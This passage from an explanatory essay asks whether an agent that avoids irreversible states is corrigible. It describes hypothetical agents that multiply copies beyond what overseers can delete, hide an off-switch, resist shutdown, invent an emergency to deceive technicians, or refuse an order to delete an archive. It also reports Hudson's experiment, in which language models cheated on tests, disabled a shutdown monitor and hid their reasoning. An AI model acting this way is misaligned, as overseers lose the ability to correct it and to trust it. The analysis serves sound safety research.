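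Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower limit on people's influence that an observer can estimate from a log. The limit depends on how often people attain their goals and how often they would by chance. For example, if 90% of passengers reach the floor they want out of four, when 25% would by chance, they have at least 1.37 bits of influence. However, the log must record what people wanted, and many logs don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, mostly measures the potential for disempowerment because transcripts rarely reveal what users truly value.

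### One failure or every option

Dead-end avoidance has a much narrower aim, which is to prevent the failure that someone has named. It ignores all other losses. If the named failure is a crash, a robot can avoid every dead-end and still start a fire that destroys a library. Similarly, a car parked at (10, 0) and one parked at (0, 0) both have p* = 0, although the first can still drive ten cells and the second can never safely move again.

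Counting options can reverse the ranking of the same states. On the dry road, a car at (5, 4) is bound to crash and will soon have no options left, but for now it can still reach five other states, counting the crash as one. A car parked at (0, 0) can reach only the crash, so it counts as having fewer options.

Empowerment gives a different answer at each horizon:

| Steps ahead | (5, 4), a dead-end | (0, 0), viable |
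|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A car that starts at (5, 4) will have crashed after three steps whatever the driver does, so the driver has no influence over the outcome. Empowerment can therefore reveal a dead-end without anyone labelling the failure, provided that failure is a single permanent state and the horizon is long enough. But zero empowerment does not imply harm, since passengers on a train that always arrives safely at the same station also have zero empowerment.

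A designer can extend dead-end avoidance by counting more outcomes as failures, such as a broken vase or a burnt library. Each addition protects one more option and leaves fewer viable states. If every lost option counted as a failure, dead-end avoidance would become the rule against irreversible transitions, which forbids all driving.

The narrow aim of avoiding dead-ends also requires less evidence from the log. For the hospital simulator with 716 patient states, a learner that avoids dead-ends has to estimate 716 values of p*. A full table of which states are reachable from which has 716², or 512,656, entries, and each needs evidence about the best route between two states.

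## Is an agent that avoids irreversible states corrigible?

A designer could name the loss of human control over the agent as one failure. An agent that avoided this failure might seem corrigible, which roughly means that it lets its overseers correct, modify or shut it down and does not work against this.

### Definitions of corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents. These requirements are hard to meet because an agent with almost any goal will achieve less of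 that goal if someone switches the agent off or gives it a different one, so it has a reason to resist correction.

Christiano (2017), in an essay also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly, to describe an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and remain in effective control of their resources. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and make it the agent's overriding objective to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide, correct and control it.

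### Losing control as the failure state

Once people can no longer correct an agent, they can't stop it from repeating its mistakes or making new ones. Losing control is therefore an irreversible state, and an agent that reliably avoids such states should stay correctable.

Formally, a state is correctable if the overseers have a strategy that will shut down or modify the agent within T steps, however it resists. The failure set contains all other states. A safe agent then stays in the viability kernel of the correctable states.

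The words "however it resists" are essential to the definition. If a robot locks its off-switch in a cabinet and keeps the key, people can switch it off only with the robot's help. Without those words, the definition would count this state as correctable.

Suppose an agent runs as several copies. Each hour the overseers can delete ten copies, and if the agent resists, the remaining copies then double. Starting from 19 copies, the number falls to 18, 16, 12, 4 and finally 0. Starting from 20, it stays at 20, and starting from 21, it rises to 22, 24 and 28. The correctable states are therefore those with at most 19 copies. They also form the kernel, because the agent can choose not to copy itself.

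An agent with 21 copies may still obey every request, so nothing looks wrong. It can return to 19 by deleting two copies, so growing from 19 to 21 was not an irreversible transition as defined earlier. But the overseers cannot reverse that growth on their own. A rule against irreversible transitions would therefore not stop the agent from escaping human control, and a designer has to specify loss of control as a failure.

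### Which states are correctable?

It is unclear what counts as a successful shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is constructing a building when someone presses its shutdown button. If the agent stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

Manipulation makes correctable states even harder to define. Suppose the overseers have a working switch, but the agent has convinced them that they will never need it. If this state counts as correctable, the agent can deceive people while staying in the kernel. If it doesn't, the definition has to distinguish deception from honest persuasion. Carey and Everitt (2023) need the same distinction in *Human Control*, where they describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately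 influencing them.

A list of forbidden tricks is unlikely to be enough. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for ways to mislead them that the penalty for "deception" does not cover. An agent that pursues some other goal inside the kernel would have the same reason to look for gaps in the definition of a correctable state.

### Can the agent recognise the boundary?

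The boundary depends on people as well as on the agent. If staff cuts leave the overseers able to delete only eight copies an hour, the limit falls from 19 copies to 15. An agent with 18 copies then becomes uncorrectable without having done anything, and it would have had to foresee the cuts to prevent this. An upgrade that let the agent's copies triple each hour instead of doubling would have the same effect, lowering the limit from 19 to 14.

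Finding the boundary exactly also means working out how well the agent could resist. Soares and colleagues consider it a mistake to build a system that searches for ways to defeat its overseers, even if everyone expects the search to fail. The kernel calculation is such a search, and although it is used here to avoid the states it finds, an agent whose goals changed later would already have the results.

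### Does staying correctable mean accepting correction?

Even an agent that recognised the boundary perfectly would meet only some of the requirements set by Soares and colleagues:

| Requirement | Does staying in the kernel ensure it? |
|---|---|
| tolerate correction | no |
| do not manipulate or deceive | only if manipulated overseers count as unable to correct the agent |
| repair broken safety measures | no, though the agent has a reason to stop them breaking |
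| preserve the ability to correct | yes |

Resistance that is bound to fail does not take an agent out of the kernel. An agent with five copies can therefore ignore a request to stop when the overseers can still delete all five within the hour. Once the only off-switch breaks, the agent also has no reason to repair it, because p* counts only the first entry into failure.

Corrigible agents and agents that avoid irreversible states also respond differently to orders. Suppose an overseer tells an agent to delete an archive permanently. A corrigible agent might warn the overseer or ask for confirmation, but it would then delete the archive. An agent that avoids all irreversible transitions would refuse. An agent that avoids only uncorrectable states would have no reason to refuse or to obey.

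Potham and Harms describe a similar case in which the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent donates the cans that are still good to a food bank. They class this as incorrigible, although it may seem sensible, because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it.

The conflict is sharpest when the order concerns the off-switch itself. If overseers ask for the switch to be replaced, and the work will leave the agent without one for an hour, an agent that never leaves the kernel has to refuse, which means resisting a modification in order to protect people's ability to modify it.

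An agent that preserves its options can have a reason to resist shutdown. In the room with the vase from the previous section, a running agent can reach seven states, but once it is off it can reach only the one it is in. A relative reachability penalty that compares the states reachable before and after an event gives 6/7 for shutdown and 3/7 for breaking the vase, so the agent would rather break the vase than let someone turn it off. Comparing with inaction removes the penalty for shutdown, because an agent that does nothing when someone presses the switch is also turned off. With this baseline, attainable utility preservation would also penalise resisting shutdown, because the agent would be able to do more than if it had done nothing.

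Finally, an agent that tries to minimise the chance of losing human oversight has a reason to control the humans. If the technicians who maintain the switch plan to leave, the agent might invent an emergency to make them stay, keeping the switch working by deceiving its overseers.

### Which idea is more basic?

In an online discussion of Harms's examples of corrigible behaviour, a reader suggested that reversibility might be the better general aim for humanity because it keeps the most moral possibilities open. Harms replied that reversibility is better seen as emerging from corrigibility than the other way round, since the corrigible action is often irreversible.

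One of the stories in Potham and Harms shows how a preference for reversible outcomes emerges. An agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether this is deliberate. If it closes the door by mistake, the principal can warm the food later, but if it wrongly leaves the door open, the food spoils and nobody can correct the error. The agent therefore closes the door and tells the principal.

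The agent prefers the reversible act here because it doesn't know what the principal wants. A clear order removes that doubt and most of the reason for caution, just as waiting loses its value when there is nothing left to learn. This supports Harms on the agent's conduct. The reader's point about humanity still holds, because overseers can order an irreversible mistake and a corrigible agent will carry it out.

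### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Avoiding uncorrectable states doesn't make an agent accept shutdown, so a designer might add a reward for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent has a reason to prevent the press if this reward is too low, and to cause it if the reward is too high.

For example, suppose an agent earns 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. By taking an action that lowers its running reward to 9, the agent can change that chance to 10% or 90%. Its expected rewards are:

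| Reward for shutdown | Leave people alone | Discourage the press | Encourage the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent leaves the shutdown decision to people only if it values shutting down about as much as continuing to run. Utility indifference keeps the two values equal by adjusting the shutdown reward as the agent's expectations change. But Soares and colleagues show that the agent then behaves as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button, which has two bad consequences.

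One problem is that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. Suppose it earns 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent values a plan by what it expects to earn if the button stays unpressed, so it values this plan at 10.

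The other is that an indifferent agent puts no value on keeping the button useful. If it writes software for construction machines, it will not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that they obey a shutdown command. An agent that avoids uncorrectable states would make that sacrifice, because otherwise the overseers might lose their only means of stopping the machines. Indifference and kernel-keeping thus fail in opposite ways, which is a reason to combine them.

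### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, combines several safety objectives in order of priority:

| Priority | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | access to the switch | minus any change in the chance that the switch works, compared with doing nothing |
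| 3 | truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | low impact | minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals |
| 5 | the task | its usefulness, between −B and B |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores. With B = 1 and a smallest possible impact penalty of 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. In a single-step game, the best policy under these weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth, which rules out the invented emergency.

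The ordered deletion remains a problem because the overseer in this game can approve or veto a proposal but cannot give an order. The agent puts low impact above the task, so it would rather propose doing nothing than deleting the archive. The switch objective is also flawed because it penalises every change, so the agent is penalised as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. If staff cuts would weaken oversight whatever the agent does, the do-nothing baseline already includes them, and the agent has no reason to compensate for them.

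Nayebi extends the result to many steps, to agents that create other agents, and to objectives learned with some error, but the extended theorem is much less informative than the single-step guarantee. It requires certain safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights, where γ is the discount factor. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, and the combined weights are more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent values the next step less than one-ninth as much as the present one. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure also contains a factor that, at γ = 0.1, exceeds a billion after ten steps.

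A corrigible agent can also do harm. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to humans implies the other. In the single-step game, an agent with the five objectives does no harm on average if shutdown is not harmful and the overseers shut the agent down whenever they expect acting to be worse than shutdown.

If an attacker may have overwritten an agent's objectives, no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, which shows that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. An agent could run an arbitrary program and misbehave only once that program finishes. An engineer may still be able to prove that a particular, simpler agent is safe.

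The problem becomes decidable if the auditor checks only a fixed number of steps, and Nayebi argues that such checks can be fast and keep the agent's internal details private. But an agent can pass such a check when it is already past the point of no return, as happened with (5, 4) after two rounds of look-ahead. An auditor that relies on sampled runs can also miss rare violations.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

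Potham and Harms think it is a mistake to treat corrigibility as one goal among others. An agent with any other ultimate goal has a reason to protect itself and that goal, and so a reason to resist correction. An agent whose only goal is to empower the principal preserves itself only because it is useful to the principal, and it shuts down when told to. It carries out tasks because the principal asks it to, and it seeks advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions.

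Corrigibility is appealing partly because an imperfect version might improve. Christiano argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent will help its overseers make it more corrigible, because it knows they would want this even if it misunderstands some of their other wishes. On this view, corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction. Being inside a viability kernel offers a weaker assurance, since an agent may have to work constantly to stay there.

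Christiano also warns against corrigibility that is only a means to an end. If an agent accepts correction because it shares its overseers' long-term values, a slight difference in those values could make the agent and its overseers adversaries. A kernel-keeper has a similar weakness if its definition of a correctable state differs slightly from its overseers'.

Harms has since found serious flaws in the proposal. A formula he had suggested for the principal's power subtracts a comparison case in which people act on their real values, as they normally do. An agent could therefore raise its score by making that case terrible. He also now thinks that the image of a basin hides a difficulty, because a small change to an agent's program may greatly change how corrigible it is.

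In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that aiming for corrigibility alone would make an early superintelligent system behave any better. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms himself calls the approach "extremely dangerous" and says that practically nobody works on corrigibility full-time. Potham and Harms propose experiments but report no results, so whether training can produce such an agent is an open question.

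### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) keeps the agent's original goal but changes how the designer rewards the agent. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same if requests sent through approved channels could not change it. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by preventing those requests.

The method first gives the agent a free choice, with every action, to accept or refuse any update that arrives. It then sets the reward to

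R(s, a, choice) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the choice is to accept

Here Q is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took action a and refused updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward. It receives the same Q whether it accepts or refuses, so the bonus makes accepting better.

Suppose a robot can walk straight to a target, at the risk of a shutdown request on the way, or make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. With made-up numbers, the values are:

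| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| straight, accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| detour, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| detour, accept | 8 | 8 + δ |

The robot now walks straight to the target and accepts shutdown if asked. It has no reason to take the detour, because refusing would lose it nothing. Hudson proves that, under some conditions, the agent does as well on its original goal as before until the first request arrives, and that no other corrigible goal does better. An extension also penalises the agent for building incorrigible agents, but it assumes that the designer knows which actions build them.

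In a simulated version of this task, agents trained with the transformation usually behaved as intended, while the alternatives almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The instructions described the goal, without any further training:

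| Instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to hide their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass the tests | 92% | – | 16% |
| pass the tests, with a way to disable the monitor | 87% | 73% | 17% |
| pursue the transformed goal | 92% | 1% | 0.1% |

The transformation almost eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown but did not reduce cheating. This is the intended result, because the transformation leaves the original goal unchanged and relies on people to correct it.

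Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do serious damage before anyone sends an update, and that it may block shutdown as an unintended side effect. For example, if the button that blocks requests lay on the robot's direct route, the robot would walk over it and press it, since this would require no detour. By Hudson's definition the robot would still be corrigible, even though its overseers could no longer stop it. A kernel-keeper would avoid the button but might ignore a request to stop. Hudson suggests adding incentives for cautious action, such as those provided by attainable utility preservation.

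### What could a log teach?

A log of an obedient agent contains little evidence about where its overseers would lose control. Suppose an agent with up to 30 copies obeyed all 500 of a company's recorded requests to stop. The log would be the same whether the overseers could delete ten copies an hour by force or only one. They would lose control above 19 copies in the first case and above one copy in the second.

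It is also harder to prove a state correctable than to prove it viable, because the overseers' strategy must work against everything the agent could do to resist, not just along one successful route. A log of a cooperative agent covers almost none of those actions. Past obedience also doesn't establish how the agent will behave later. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might do what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, its log could look exactly like that of an agent that would always obey.

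Hudson's method also needs evidence about refusals. When nobody sends an update, accepting and refusing have the same result, so the agent can learn about both from ordinary log entries. But after a request, only a refusal shows what would have happened if the agent had carried on. Hudson therefore has the agent refuse some requests during training and gradually reduces how often it does so. A log in which the agent always obeyed contains no refusals, and ordinary entries are a poor substitute because people tend to intervene when something has gone wrong.

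Describing the failure in words, as researchers have done for robots when they had no recorded accidents, would also be difficult. A short program can check whether a robot is too close to an obstacle, but not whether people could still stop an agent that resisted.

Overseers could collect better evidence in drills, using a test agent that deliberately resists inside a closed system. They would record how quickly people respond and how often the switch works. By the earlier calculation, about 3,000 successful shutdowns in a row would put the failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That figure would hold only for the kinds of resistance tested and the people on duty. The overseers would have to repeat the drills after every upgrade to the agent and every cut in staff, since either can move the boundary without changing the agent's recorded behaviour.
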